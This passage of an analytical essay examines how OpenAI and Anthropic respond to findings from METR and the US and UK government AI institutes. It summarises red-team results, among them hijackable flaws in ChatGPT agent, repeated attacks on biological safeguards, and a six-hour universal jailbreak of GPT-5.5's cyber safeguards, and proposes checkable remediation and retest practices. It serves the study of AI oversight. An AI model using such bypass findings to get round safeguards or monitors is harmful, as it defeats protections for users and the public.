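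METR and OpenAI also counted the results differently. METR says the card indicated that OpenAI had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8. The difference probably comes from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented and says it clarified the criteria. METR considers the request only partly met, because OpenAI described its decision as a "holistic process" without publishing the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

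Readers cannot fully trace what OpenAI did about this request. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. In discussing OpenAI's response on the criteria, METR's account originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the deleted passage was evidence of how OpenAI responded to the one urgent request that METR considered unfinished.

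### Flaws that government institutes reported

Companies have responded quickly to some flaws in their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past the protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but does not mention a retest.

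UK AISI's work with OpenAI did include retests. Starting in May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed reports, which led it to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

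OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that worked on everything required sophisticated methods, and developing it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI had given the testers advantages that criminals lack, by switching off its account bans and letting them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. This account is OpenAI's, but the institute publicly welcomed it and directed readers to it, which would have been unlikely if OpenAI had misrepresented the institute's view.

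Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. According to Blockchain News, the institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and the company patched the weaknesses they found and redesigned part of the system.

In a 2026 case, OpenAI responded to an outside finding, but nobody outside the company confirmed that the response was enough. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute said a configuration problem had kept it from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

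These cases show that the Belfer figure does not reflect general indifference. They are a favourable sample, though, because most come from the companies' own announcements. They also involve flaws that a company has its own reasons to fix, because an agent that attackers can hijack is bad for customers. Publishing criteria, as METR requested, would not have benefited OpenAI in this way and would have limited its later decisions. Companies may well respond faster to findings about a defect than to those about how they judge risk, but there are too few cases here to establish that.

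### What would make a response checkable

Outsiders could check a company's response much more easily if it named the finding, set a deadline, gave a reason for any refusal, and included a retest. The table shows how fully the OpenAI cases met these conditions.

| Case | Named finding | Deadline | Reason for refusal | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review | Recommendations summarised, without saying who made each one | Only changes possible within 14 business days were in scope | Published for 3 of 11 | METR read the final paper but did not repeat the tests |
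| CAISI and ChatGPT agent | Two flaws, described generally | None published; fixed in one business day | Not needed | None mentioned |
| UK AISI and biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports, few described | None published; roughly weekly meetings | None published | Yes, repeatedly |
| UK AISI and GPT-5.5 | One general method of attack | None reported | Not needed | Final version not verified |

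A named finding needs a number, the version of the model that the evaluator tested, and a statement of what would count as fixing the problem. Otherwise the evaluator and the company can disagree about whether the company has addressed it, as METR and OpenAI did about the criteria. The gpt-oss totals are also hard to reconcile. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent, which leaves only 5 recommendations to account for the other 6 urgent ones. The reviewers' lists may have overlapped, and a numbered list would show whether they did. Charnock and colleagues make the related point that readers of a report can judge whether a proposed action is adequate only if they know the finding and the evidence in some detail.

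Deadlines for fixes should depend on the problem. A company can often block an attack within days, while retraining a model may take months. If the model is not yet public, its release is the natural deadline, because after that the company's customers bear the risk.

A company could promise to answer its evaluators' recommendations the way the US Department of Transportation must answer those of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. By law, however, the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department, with a timetable for what it will adopt and detailed reasons for what it refuses. The board publicly records whether it finds each response acceptable. A company could adopt this arrangement without giving evaluators any power over its releases.

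A company's reasons are harder to judge when its policy is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, but many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a planned response was adequate or whether the company had kept its word.

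The retest matters most. Preferably, the evaluator who found the problem should run it on the version that customers will use. It should include new variations of the attack, because a company can train a model to resist one known method while similar methods still work. It should also include enough attempts to detect a partial repair. If a repair cut an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, which could make the repair look complete. The evaluator would need 59 attempts, all failures, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

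Findings about a company's reasoning need a different kind of retest, in which the same reviewer examines the next version of the argument. METR came close to this in 2026 when it reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports. The August report covered newer models and used new evidence, so the comparison was not exact, but METR could see whether its earlier objections still applied.

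A company could show whether it has fixed a flaw without publishing the flaw's full details. It could give those details to the evaluator and a government institute, and publish only the finding's reference number, its severity, the repair deadline, and whether the repair had passed a retest. Attackers would learn little from that list, and researchers could count unresolved findings directly.
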